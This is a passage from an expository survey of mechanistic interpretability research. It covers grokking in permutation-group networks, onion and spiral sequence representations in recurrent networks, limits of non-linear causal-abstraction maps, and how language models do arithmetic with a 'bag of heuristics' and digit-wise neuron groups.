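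All 100 networks have neurons that carry one representation and follow cosets, so both earlier accounts seemed to hold everywhere. Only inspection of the failed proofs showed that the neurons in nearly half of the networks do not fit together as the formula requires. The ρ-set account is therefore consistent across networks for individual neurons, but less so for the circuits they form.

### Computing the result of training in advance

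In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) asked whether one can predict from the task alone what these networks will learn. They used the same task and training setup as Stander and colleagues. From the multiplication table of S5, they computed 16 directions, out of the 120 available to the embeddings, that a network should need to generalize. These directions correspond to the 16 entries of the matrices in a 4 × 4 representation. The two candidates of this size are the standard representation and its product with the sign.

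Ordinary networks took a median of 64,050 steps to generalize. When Jeong and colleagues restricted the embeddings from the start of training to the 16 directions, the median fell to 150 steps. Networks restricted to 16 random directions did not fit their training data.

They also removed the directions. If the embeddings can carry only the sign, for example, the network can't distinguish the 60 even permutations from one another, or the 60 odd ones. At best, it can work out whether the answer is even or odd and guess among 60 candidates, which gives an accuracy of 1/60. Across 163 combinations of group, task and restriction, the trained networks' accuracy levelled off within 3 percent of the predicted ceiling on average.

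One of their controls bears on the dispute between matrices and cosets. Networks whose embeddings could use only a truncated set of coset functions, which covers part of the 16 directions, never generalized. Networks that received the full set, which covers all 16, generalized as quickly as those that received the matrix entries. This fits the circuit that Wu and colleagues describe, which needs a neuron for every pair of vectors. Information about where a permutation sends object 1 is not enough without information about the other four objects. However, the experiment tests only the embeddings and not how the hidden layer combines them, which is where the first two accounts differ.

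In 20 networks trained without restrictions, the embeddings moved towards the 16 directions long before accuracy on unseen pairs improved. Early on, the networks relied mostly on the sign, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. After 10,000 steps, the sign accounted for 96 percent of the part of the logits that reflects the group's structure, although the sign alone cannot give accuracy above 1/60.

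All 20 networks ended up favouring the standard representation over its product with the sign, and Jeong and colleagues do not know why. Shifting the starting weights slightly towards the other representation reversed the preference in all ten networks they tried. The reason may be that a complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the alternative, according to Wu and colleagues. If so, the preference should weaken in networks with a much wider hidden layer, but nobody seems to have tested this.

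The prediction is also less exact for individual networks than for the group. At the end of training, the median network had 90.5 percent of its embeddings' squared norm in the 16 directions, but eight of the 20 had only between 33 and 58 percent there and still answered unseen questions correctly. So we can predict from the mathematics of the task which directions the networks move towards, but how far each one moves, and what the rest of its embeddings contain, varies from seed to seed.

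## Intervening on hidden states: onion representations in recurrent networks

The explanations of modular addition and permutation multiplication all locate information in particular directions or planes of a network's vectors. This fits the linear representation hypothesis. Many interpretability methods assume that hypothesis, so they can only find information stored this way. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, started from the same assumption when they studied networks that memorize a sequence. The assumption failed for the smallest networks, which store the tokens in the same directions but at different magnitudes.

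### Repeating a sequence from memory

Unlike a transformer, a recurrent network can't look back at earlier positions. It keeps a single vector, the hidden state, and updates it with each token it reads. Csordás and colleagues used a design called the gated recurrent unit (GRU). At step t it combines the new token's embedding x with the previous state h as follows:

- update gate: z = σ(W₁x + U₁h + b₁)
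- reset gate: r = σ(W₂x + U₂h + b₂)
- candidate: u = tanh(W₃x + U₃(r ⊙ h) + b₃)
- new state: (1 − z) ⊙ h + z ⊙ u

The matrices W and U and the vectors b are weights. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, σ maps each number to between 0 and 1, and tanh maps each number to between −1 and 1. Each entry of the state, called a channel, has its own update gate. A gate of 1 overwrites the channel with the candidate, a gate of 0 keeps the old value, and a gate in between mixes the two.

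In the repeat task, the network reads up to nine tokens, each picked at random from 30 symbols, followed by a marker that means "start". It must then output the sequence in order, receiving at each step the token it has just output (autoregressive feedback). When the marker arrives, the hidden state is the only record of the sequence. There are about 20 trillion sequences of length nine, too many for the network to memorize.

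The researchers trained five networks at each state size, from 48 to 1,024 channels, on a million sequences. The 48-channel networks got 95 percent of new sequences entirely right, the 64-channel networks 97 percent, and the larger ones nearly all.

### One subspace for each position

The first hypothesis was that the state works like a row of drawers, with a separate linear subspace for the token at each position. If so, one could replace the contents of one drawer and leave the others alone. Ordinary activation patching replaces whole vectors or single channels, but a subspace may run diagonally across many channels. The researchers therefore used a variant of distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions to patch. It works like this:

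1. Pick a target sequence, such as b d a c, and some of its positions, such as 1 and 3.
2. Make two altered copies. The base has random tokens at the chosen positions (x d y c), and the source has random tokens everywhere else (b k a m).
3. Run the trained network on both copies and save the two final states.
4. Rotate both states into new coordinates with a matrix R. A second matrix assigns each new coordinate to one position or to none.
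5. Copy the coordinates for positions 1 and 3 from the source into the base, rotate back, and let the network output a sequence.

The intervention succeeds if the network outputs b d a c. Neither copy contained this sequence, so the copied coordinates must carry the tokens at positions 1 and 3 without changing the tokens at 2 and 4. The researchers keep the network's weights fixed and train only the rotation and the assignment to make the intervention succeed as often as possible.

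It worked for the two largest sizes and failed for the rest, so the researchers tried a second hypothesis, that each subspace holds a pair of neighbouring tokens. The sequence b d a c would become the pairs (b, d), (d, a) and (a, c). This suits a network that receives each output as its next input, because after it outputs d, it can look for the pair that begins with d and output a. Pairs can't be the whole mechanism, because in b a c a d two pairs begin with a, and the networks still repeat such sequences correctly.

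To test the second hypothesis, the researchers changed one token at a time and patched both pairs that contain it. The success rates for the two hypotheses, in percent, were:

| Channels | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per token | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| One subspace per pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

Wherever each token has its own subspace, patching pairs also works, so the second row can't be much lower than the first. The pair hypothesis therefore explains more than the single-token hypothesis at 256 channels and perhaps at 128, but neither explains the networks with 48 and 64 channels.

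### Tokens at different scales

The update gates provided a clue. In a network with 1,024 channels, the gates closed sharply and at different positions for different channels, so each step froze a new set of channels. In a network with 64 channels, all the gates closed gradually and together.

Suppose the gates of every channel are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01 at three successive steps. The first token enters at a scale of 0.9, and the two later updates shrink it only to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.80. The second token ends at about 0.10 and the third at 0.01. The state is then a sum of the three tokens' vectors at decreasing scales, but only roughly, because the candidate u also depends on the previous state. The researchers call this an onion representation, because the decoder has to peel off the largest layer to reach the next one.

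A small example shows how the peeling works. Let the scales be 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and let three tokens have the vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1). The state for the sequence B A C is

1 · (0, 1) + 0.1 · (1, 0) + 0.01 · (−1, −1) = (0.09, 0.99)

The decoder scores each token by multiplying its vector with the state entry by entry and adding the results. It outputs the token with the highest score and subtracts that token at its scale:

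| Step | State | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Output | Subtract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.09, 0.99) | 0.09 | 0.99 | −1.08 | B | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0.09, −0.01) | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.08 | A | (0.1, 0) |
| 3 | (−0.01, −0.01) | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 | C | |

The network can do the subtraction because it receives each token as input right after outputting it. This also works for repeated tokens. The state for B B C contains B at a scale of 1.1, and removing one layer leaves B at a scale of 0.1 for the second step.

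No direction reads the second token alone. A direction v gives the reading

v · h = 1 · (v · first token) + 0.1 · (v · second token) + 0.01 · (v · third token)

For a reading along a direction v not to depend on the first token, v would have to give the same value for A, B and C. But the second token uses the same three vectors, so the reading wouldn't depend on that token either. Any direction that responds to one position therefore responds to all of them, and the same argument rules out a separate subspace for each position.

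Csordás and colleagues also built a toy model that stores tokens this way, with each scale 0.4 times the one before. They trained only the token vectors and the output layer, and all five versions repeated every test sequence correctly. The factor has to be below a half so that the later scales together stay smaller than the current one. At 0.4, they add up to at most 0.67 times the current scale, but at 0.6 they could add up to 1.5 times. The toy model shows that an onion is enough for the task, but not that the GRUs use one.

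### Editing one layer of the onion

If a GRU uses an onion representation, adding the difference between two token vectors at the right scale should change a single token. To replace the A in B A C with C, we add 0.1 · (C − A) = (−0.2, −0.1) to the state. The result is (−0.11, 0.89), which decodes to B C C.

The researchers did this to the GRUs, with a learned vector e for each token and a learned scale for position j:

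new state = old state + s ⊙ (e_new − e_old), where s = gγʲ + βj + b

Each channel has its own g, γ, β and b. The first term lets the scale shrink by a constant factor from one position to the next. The edit gave the right sequence in 83 percent of cases for networks with 48 channels and 87 percent for those with 64. The linear interventions had reached at most 1 percent on these networks. When the researchers fixed γ and β at 1, which rules out exponential shrinking, only 21 percent of the edits worked.

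However, the edit was just as successful on the large networks, where the linear interventions also worked, reaching 91 to 95 percent for networks with 256 or more channels. The researchers suggest that the large networks' gates also close one after another, so a mixture of channels that shrink at different rates can imitate them. A successful edit alone therefore doesn't show that a network uses an onion representation.

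More informative is a comparison with networks that receive no feedback. During the output phase, the researchers gave these networks only a blank symbol, so they could not use feedback to peel off layers. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Channels, without feedback | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per token | 6 | 37 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
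| One subspace per pair | 18 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion edit | 24 | 41 | 76 | 92 | 96 | 98 |

At 64 channels, the linear method finds subspaces in the networks without feedback, so its failure on the networks with feedback is unlikely to be a defect of the method. The onion edit does poorly on the networks without feedback, so it doesn't fit every small network. The comparison is weaker at 48 channels, because no method did well on the networks without feedback, which also performed worse on the task.

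Probes support the same conclusion. The researchers trained several decoders to recover the sequence from the final state of the networks with 64 channels and feedback:

- a linear probe recovered 1 percent of the sequences
- a probe with a hidden layer recovered 4 percent
- a new GRU without feedback recovered 25 percent
- a new GRU with feedback recovered 98 percent
- a probe that peels off one scaled token after another recovered 97 percent

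The peeling probe also recovered 96 percent of the sequences from the networks without feedback, so its success isn't specific to onions. The failure of the probe with a hidden layer is more informative, because that probe is nonlinear but has to produce all the tokens at once, which is hard to do from an onion representation.

### Three solutions to one task

The linear methods failed completely only at 48 and 64 channels. At 128 channels, patching single tokens failed, patching pairs worked about half the time, and a linear probe recovered 31 percent of the sequences. At 256 channels and above, at least one linear intervention worked almost every time, and the linear probe recovered at least 89 percent. The paper's introduction includes 128 among the sizes with a subspace for each position, but the success rates support this only for 512 and 1,024.

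The researchers attribute the onion to the network's small hidden state. Thirty symbols at nine positions make 270 combinations, which is a lot to tell apart in 64 dimensions, whereas an onion needs only 30 directions. But the networks without feedback also had 64 channels, and a linear probe recovered 89 percent of their sequences. A small state seems to lead to an onion only when the network also receives feedback.

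A single onion representation is unfamiliar but not messy, because one rule for the scales covers all nine positions. The messiness is in how networks differ, since the same architecture trained on the same task stored sequences differently depending on the size of the hidden state.

### What the onion refutes

In their survey, Lee and colleagues count the onion among the counterexamples to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent all features as directions. One solid counterexample is enough to refute that claim. The onion doesn't contradict the weak form, that networks represent some features as directions, and the larger GRUs are further examples of it.

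The survey also argues that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. In the onion result, the feature is the token at a given position, the place is the final state, and the data are random sequences. Changing the number of channels or removing the feedback changes whether the token is represented linearly.

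*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims in the linear representation hypothesis, that a network represents features linearly and that they can be read out linearly. It cites the onion as an alternative to the hypothesis, but only the second claim clearly fails for the idealized onion. The state is a sum of vectors, one for each token and scaled by the token's position, which looks linear by the first claim. But the vectors for A in first place and A in second place point the same way, so no linear readout can distinguish a large amount of one from a small amount of the other.

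The result may not carry over to large models. An onion representation works well for recalling a sequence from one end to the other, but it doesn't give access to arbitrary positions on demand, as Csordás and colleagues acknowledge. They suspect that large language models may still develop similar codes, because these models have to pack an enormous number of features into a comparatively small residual stream, but they did not test this.

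### When any map is allowed

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that non-linear methods can make the search for information in a network meaningless, even though they seem a natural way to find information stored non-linearly.

Causal abstraction is the theory behind interventions like the ones on the GRUs. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if swapping one of the algorithm's intermediate values has the same effect on the output as swapping the matching part of the network. An alignment map translates the network's state into coordinates in which each value of the algorithm has its own place. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation as its map, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

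Their theorem says that, without a restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. Besides that the network solves the task, it assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as with text
- no two inputs produce the same hidden state
- in each layer, some state leads to each possible output
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the steps of the algorithm

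Roughly, this is enough because, if every input has its own state, the map can act as a lookup table that matches each state to the value the algorithm would have computed for that input. After a swap, the map can send the result to a state that leads to the output the algorithm requires, and the third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. The intervention therefore succeeds because of the map alone, and its success is not evidence about how the network computes.

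Experiments show that such maps can be found in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the same kind of task that the GPT-2 circuit performs, choosing the right one of two names. With a powerful non-linear map, the algorithm fitted randomly initialized models of every size perfectly, although a model with random weights can't do the task. With a linear map, the fit during training followed the largest model's own performance more closely. But even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task.

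Philosophers faced this problem with early theories of computation, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recall in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Those theories held that a physical system performs a computation if some mapping matches its states to the computation's states. "Triviality arguments" convinced many that this was too permissive, because almost anything counts as performing a computation if the theory allows any mapping. Geiger, who also worked on the onion paper, and his co-authors recommend studying the question through generalization and prediction.

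Testing whether maps generalize does expose some of the empty ones. A map that Sutter and colleagues trained on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with other names. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to expect linear features. Otherwise, they say, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed rule for doing so.

The onion edit is a non-linear map from states to tokens, but it is far from arbitrary. For 64 channels it has 30 token vectors and four scaling vectors, or 2,176 learned parameters. A rotation in 64 dimensions has 2,016 free parameters, before counting the assignment of coordinates to positions. The onion edit did far better on these networks than the rotation, with about the same flexibility. It also failed on most sequences in the small networks without feedback, where a map that could fit anything would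 have succeeded.

The onion edit shows that the network's state responds to it as predicted, but it is still a weaker test than the linear intervention in one respect. The linear intervention copies its new values from the network's own state on another sequence, while the onion edit uses token vectors that the researchers learned for the purpose.

Linear maps can also make an unused feature look causal. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose we patch the state along a line halfway between these two directions, from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man. If the neuron's value is −1 for the man and +1 for the woman, the patch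 moves the state by 1 along each of the two directions, which can turn "is" into "are". Gender then appears to control the verb, although the neuron affects nothing. The paper reports such features in pretrained models, for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

A high success rate is therefore not enough evidence for a linear subspace. The gates of the largest GRUs provide independent evidence because they freeze different channels at different positions.

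### From an onion to a spiral

Csordás and colleagues expected other gated networks to learn onion representations too. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, using a network that reads an English word as a series of phonemes (speech sounds) and then reproduces it. The network is an LSTM, an older relative of the GRU, and its state has two parts with 128 channels each. It learned the 30,000 most frequent English words and also repeats 97 percent of invented words that sound English.

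To isolate each phoneme's contribution, the researchers subtracted the state before the phoneme from the state after it. The contributions shrank from one position to the next, as in an onion. In untrained networks of the same design they stayed about the same size, so the network learned to shrink them. But a phoneme's contribution also changed direction with position. Its directions were similar at neighbouring positions and nearly at right angles at distant ones, whereas in a pure onion the direction would stay the same.

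The researchers therefore propose a spiral, in which each phoneme's vector shrinks and also turns by a fixed angle per position. They compared it with the onion formula and with linear subspaces by replacing one phoneme in the state and checking whether the network produced the intended word. The success rates were:

| Method | The intended result is an invented word | The intended result is a real word |
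|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| One subspace per pair | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Onion | 63.1% | 90.1% |
| Spiral | 72.3% | 92.7% |

The linear subspaces fail here too, and that finding is more robust than the spiral's advantage over the onion, which is smaller and depends on the test. When the words before and after the edit were both real, the two methods did equally well, at 99.6 and 99.4 percent. The spiral did better on invented words, and extra flexibility doesn't explain its lead because it has fewer learned parameters than the onion formula. Adding the rotation to a plain shrinking scale raised accuracy from 64 to 72 percent.

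The onion formula can already turn a vector to some extent because each channel shrinks at its own rate. Adding the rotation to that formula lowered accuracy from 65 to 62 percent. Momeni and colleagues also tried a scale that changes by a constant amount per position instead of a constant factor, and it did as well as the onion formula. The evidence for a specifically exponential scale in this network is therefore weak.

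Some of the failures come from the language, not the geometry. The spiral edit's success rate rose from 72 to 87 percent when the researchers left out words with three-phoneme combinations absent from the training words. The network reproduces a state less reliably when that state represents a sequence not allowed in English, an effect that cannot appear with random tokens.

The same team looked for the pattern in electrode recordings from the auditory cortex of epilepsy patients listening to sentences. The change in the brain's response from one phoneme to the next also shrank later in a word, even among phonemes that were about equally predictable. There were too few recordings to test for a rotation, and they can't show whether the brain uses the size of the response to keep track of position.

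The spiral was found in a single trained LSTM, and the GRUs' solution had changed with size. A larger LSTM might turn each phoneme far enough to give every position its own subspace, which Momeni and colleagues suggest testing next. Csordás and colleagues studied GRUs partly because of state-space models, a newer kind of recurrent network that competes with transformers, but neither team tested them.

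## Ablating single neurons: arithmetic in language models as a bag of heuristics

The networks in the previous cases were each trained on a single task and had at most a few layers. Large language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and their hundreds of thousands of neurons are also used for everything else the models do. Researchers therefore began by locating the parts that matter for a sum. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) then examined single neurons and concluded that the models calculate with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules without one overall algorithm, which is a messier account than two earlier ones.

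### From the numbers to the answer

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, traced how information moves through a model as it answers questions such as "What is the product of 11 and 17?" Their main model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. They took two questions that differed only in the numbers and used activation patching to copy activations from one to the other, one attention or MLP block at a time. They then measured how far the probabilities moved towards the answer to the question the activations came from.

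Three stages stood out. Early MLP blocks process each number at its own position. Attention in layers 11 to 18 then copies information about the numbers to the last position, where the model produces its answer. MLP blocks around layer 20 process that information at the last position.

To check that these later blocks hold the result, Stolfo and colleagues chose pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. If a block carries only the result, copying its output between two such questions should change nothing. When the answers differed, the later MLP blocks at the last position accounted for 40.2 percent of the total effect of all MLP blocks, measured on a logarithmic scale. When the answers were the same, their share fell to 4.4 percent. The results were similar in three other models. This is good evidence about where the result first appears, but it doesn't show how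 the MLP blocks compute it.

### Rough size and exact remainders

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, proposed an explanation of how language models add. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of numbers up to 260, after which it got 99.74 percent of unseen sums right. For the question "Put together 15 and 93", they converted each layer's output into scores for the possible answers. Some layers raised the scores of all numbers near the correct answer, 108. Others raised the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number, such as all even numbers when the divisor is 2.

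These scores could be written as a sum of waves, a few of which were strong. Waves with long periods marked the rough size of the answer, and waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 marked its remainders. A wave of period 10 places the numbers around a circle that repeats every ten steps, so the remainder part resembles the modular addition networks. Ordinary sums don't wrap around, so the model also needs the rough size to distinguish between answers with the same remainders.

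Zhou and colleagues then filtered out one kind of wave at a time. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was:

| Waves removed | From MLP blocks | From attention blocks | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Short periods | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

With long waves removed from the MLP blocks, the model still got the last digit right but missed the answer by 10, 50 or 100. With short waves removed from the attention blocks, it missed by less than 6. So the MLP blocks mostly estimate the size of the answer, and attention mostly handles the remainders. These roles overlap, though, because removing the short waves from both kinds of block does far more damage than removing them from attention alone.

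The waves come from ordinary training on text. GPT-2-small reached 54 percent accuracy when Zhou and colleagues trained it on addition from random weights, but 100 percent when they gave it the number embeddings of a pretrained model. GPT-J, which they prompted without any fine-tuning, showed the same short periods, and 93 percent of its errors were multiples of 10. All the errors they recorded for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also multiples of 10, but this is weak evidence of waves, because any procedure that works out the last digit separately would make the same mistakes.

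### From blocks to neurons

Nikankin and colleagues thought that the waves were only part of a more complex mechanism. They studied pretrained Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without fine-tuning. Each prompt had four tokens, such as "226 − 68 =", with operands up to 300. For each of the four operations, they used 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to evaluate it. They used only prompts that the model answered correctly.

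Patching whole blocks revealed much the same route as before. In Llama3-8B, the main example, three attention heads copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the last position. Addition, subtraction and division need six heads in all, and multiplication needs 20. A linear probe can read the answer accurately only at the last position, starting at layer 16. The circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96.

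That figure is based on an unusual score. For each prompt, the researchers divided the logit of the right answer by the highest logit of any token. The score is 1 if the model answers correctly, but it is still 0.95 if the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has the highest logit, 20. They then rescaled the score so that a model with every part replaced by its average output gets 0. A faithfulness of 0.96 therefore doesn't mean that the circuit answers 96 percent of the prompts correctly.

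Next they patched individual neurons in the later MLP blocks and found that few had a large effect. Keeping the 200 most important neurons per layer, about 1.5 percent, was enough for high faithfulness, which comes to 3,200 neurons per operation over 16 layers. On average, the sets for two operations shared 54 percent of their combined neurons, or about 70 percent of each set.

The researchers plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and found that many plots showed simple shapes, such as a diagonal band (a range of results) or evenly spaced stripes (a remainder). They sorted the rules into five types:

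- *range*: a number or the result lies in an interval, such as 150 to 180
- *modulo*: it leaves a particular remainder, for example when divided by 5
- *pattern*: it has particular digits, such as a 5 in the tens place
- *identical operands*: the two numbers are equal
- *multi-result*: the answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers (only for division)

To match neurons to rules automatically, they listed all the prompts that fit a rule and the same number of prompts that activated the neuron most strongly. For rules about the result, they also multiplied the activation by the amount the neuron adds to the correct answer's logit. If the two lists shared at least 60 percent of their prompts, they counted the neuron as an example of the rule. This matched 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons to at least one rule.

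### Working through 226 − 68

Some of the neurons that this prompt activates only prepare information. In the first layer of Llama3-8B, one neuron responds to numbers above 100, which include 226, and another to numbers that end in 8, which include 68. In later layers, the prompt also activates neurons with rules about a single operand, such as "the first number is even". These neurons often don't promote any sensible answer but supply features to later neurons. Nikankin and colleagues call them indirect heuristics.

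Direct heuristics raise the answers. A neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. It can't pick out 158, but other neurons divide up the numbers differently. As a simplified illustration, suppose that four neurons respond to the prompt and that each adds one point to every number that fits its rule:

| Rule for the result | 158 | 152 | 168 | 458 |
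|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Has a 5 in the tens place | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Only 158 gets all four points. If we remove the neuron for the range, 158 ties with 458 and 758. If we remove the neuron for the last digit, it ties with 152 and 155. If we remove either one of the other two neurons, 158 still wins. Real neurons contribute different amounts, and many more of them take part, so losing one rule may do no harm.

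### Removing neurons by rule

If the rules describe what the neurons do, removing all the neurons for one rule should lower accuracy mainly on prompts that fit it. For each rule, Nikankin and colleagues set its neurons to zero and tested 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that didn't. On the prompts that fit, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percent from an initial 95 percent. For most rules, it fell less on the other prompts.

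The researchers give two reasons why so much accuracy remained. Many neurons miss some of the prompts that their rule covers, and each prompt activates neurons for several rules. They therefore ran a second experiment in which they chose the neurons to remove separately for each prompt. They listed the rules that fit the prompt's numbers and answer, then removed the neurons that matched those rules best. Accuracy dropped far more than when they removed the same number of neurons for rules that didn't fit. This happened in all four models, most strongly in the two Llama models.

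This second experiment is the best evidence for the account. The researchers chose which neurons to ablate using the rules alone, without measuring which ones mattered on that prompt, and ablating them made the model answer incorrectly.

The rules were much less useful for explaining wrong answers. Llama3-8B gets 97 percent of additions right but only 84 percent of multiplications. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that it answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons had rules that fit the prompts it got wrong, contrary to their suspicion that too few rules applied to those prompts. The neurons added slightly less to the right answer's logit on those prompts. That difference explains little, because these neurons supply most of the support for the answer, and the right answer probably had less support whenever the model chose a different one.

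### The rules during training

A model might first learn a different method and replace it with rules later. Nikankin and colleagues looked for signs of this in Pythia-6.9B, because its developers had published copies of the model from many points in training. They started at step 23,000, the earliest copy that was reasonably good at arithmetic, and examined a copy every 10,000 steps until training ended at step 143,000.

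The neurons that matched rules in the final model took on those rules gradually. In earlier copies of the model, they accounted for an average of 79 percent of the rule neurons' total contribution. Removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules fit a prompt reduced accuracy to nearly zero in every copy, while removing random neurons from the same pool reduced it much less.

This is reasonable evidence that no other method dominated after step 23,000, but Pythia-6.9B is a poor model for the question. At the end of training it answers 30 percent of additions and 4 percent of subtractions correctly. Its best result, 75 percent on division, is inflated because the answer to half of those prompts is 0. The experiment used only prompts that each copy answered correctly, so its subtraction results cover only the few problems the model got right.

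### Weighing the case for a bag of rules

The knockouts show that the rules predict fairly well which neurons matter for which prompts, but not that the rules describe how the model computes. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 is by definition very active on 226 − 68, and zeroing a very active neuron usually does more damage than zeroing a nearly inactive one. We would expect this whether the neuron is an independent rule or one step in an organized procedure that happens to be active in that range. The interventions on permutation networks had the same weakness, since they worked equally well on networks that could not use cosets.

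A stricter test would replace each neuron's activation with the value its rule predicts and check whether the model still answers correctly. For example, the rule might give a fixed value when the result lies between 150 and 180 and zero otherwise. McCracken and colleagues ran this kind of test for modular addition, replacing neurons with waves.

The rules also leave out a large part of the calculation. A neuron that responds when the result is between 150 and 180 needs a rough value for 226 − 68. A weighted sum can supply that value if the last position holds the sizes of both numbers along some direction. A rule about the result's remainder needs something more, such as the circular representations in the modular addition networks. Nikankin and colleagues describe what the neurons detect but not how. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) tries to fill this gap by arguing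 that models store numbers on a helix.

People chose the five types of rule by looking at plots, as the researchers acknowledge, so the method can find only patterns that people recognize. The researchers also inspected the 9 percent of neurons that matched none of these types and found no clear pattern.

The matching threshold is also easier to meet by chance for broad rules than for narrow ones. Half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron that has nothing to do with evenness should overlap with that rule about 50 percent of the time, not far below the required 60. For a narrow range of results, chance overlap is close to zero. The algorithm also tries many rules on each neuron, including 83 different remainders for each number that a remainder rule can apply to. A breakdown by how many prompts each rule covers would make the figure of 91 percent easier to interpret.

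Even a label that matches a neuron well can be imprecise. One subtraction neuron in layer 29 is labeled "the result is divisible by 8", but the ten numbers that its output weights raise most are all divisible by 16: 96, 192, 224, 288, 336, 384, 576, 608, 672 and 768. The list of possible rules only includes divisors up to 15, so the neuron could not have been labeled "divisible by 16".

The choice of prompts also limits the conclusion. The team used only prompts that the models answered correctly, so it found the neurons behind successful calculations, which can make the mechanism look more orderly than it is. Every number was a single token, so the models had to produce the whole answer in one step. The column addition that children learn works on numbers of any length, and it outperforms a large collection of rules mostly on long numbers. These experiments could not show whether the models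 have such a method, because answers had to stay below 1,000 in the Llama models and at most 520 in the other two.

### Whether a bag of rules is an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues contrast the bag of rules with both a "robust" algorithm and memorized answers. In the broad sense, the bag is an algorithm, since it is a fixed procedure that tests many conditions at once, adds up the points and chooses the number with the highest total. The procedure in the table above resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, with a range added to handle sums that do not wrap around.

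Modular addition networks also add up the outputs of many neurons, but they count as tidy because one formula describes all the neurons. The language-model neurons have no such formula yet. One short description would be enough for the whole collection if its rules covered every range and remainder evenly, and the collection would then be tidy despite its size. If coverage is patchy, each rule has to be described separately, and many need a list of exceptions.

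The evidence so far favours patchy coverage. Many neurons miss prompts that their rule covers, some have two or three labels, and a sizeable minority of each operation's neurons doesn't carry over to another operation. The account has many more parts and exceptions than the one Zhou and colleagues gave, which makes it messier on two of the three criteria. The third, whether models differ from one another, is harder to judge. The four models gave similar results, but the researchers looked for the same types of rule in each.

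The bag of heuristics is also more ordered than its name suggests. The neurons' final contributions can be added in any order, but those neurons depend on earlier ones, which depend on the attention heads that deliver the numbers. A chain of steps in a fixed order is a large part of what people usually mean by an algorithm.

Similar questions have come up about a network that plays Othello, which other researchers also described as a bag of heuristics.

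### Digits as an order behind the rules

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, suggest that many of the rules are parts of a tidier procedure, in which separate groups of neurons compute the hundreds, tens and units. They tested Llama 3 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) and the open model OLMo 2 (7 billion). All three models read a number such as 347 as one token, so the input doesn't force them to treat the digits separately.

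For each digit position, they selected the group of neurons whose activations best distinguished the possible digit sums. They then patched one group at a time. For example, they ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the activations of its units group with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If the groups are independent, only the last digit should change, giving 573.

In the smaller Llama model, the answer changed as predicted in 51 percent of cases for the units digit, 33 percent for tens and 68.5 percent for hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 24, 15 and 33.5 percent, so either that model processes digits less separately or the method is worse at finding the separation. When the answer didn't change as intended, it often changed to something else. In the units experiment on the smaller model, the probability of the original answer fell by 79 percentage points. The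 probability of the intended answer rose by 31 points, that of other mixtures of the two answers' digits by 18, and that of numbers that were not mixtures by about 30.

This explanation is simpler to state but involves far more neurons. In the smaller Llama model, about 60 percent of a layer's neurons belong to one of the three groups, compared with the 1.5 percent that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

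The groups don't seem to handle carrying, the hard part of adding by digits. When Baeumel and colleagues patched the units group so that the last digits would add up to 12 instead of 8, the model usually kept the old tens digit and answered 572 instead of 582. Some other part of the model must handle carries, but the researchers did not look for it.

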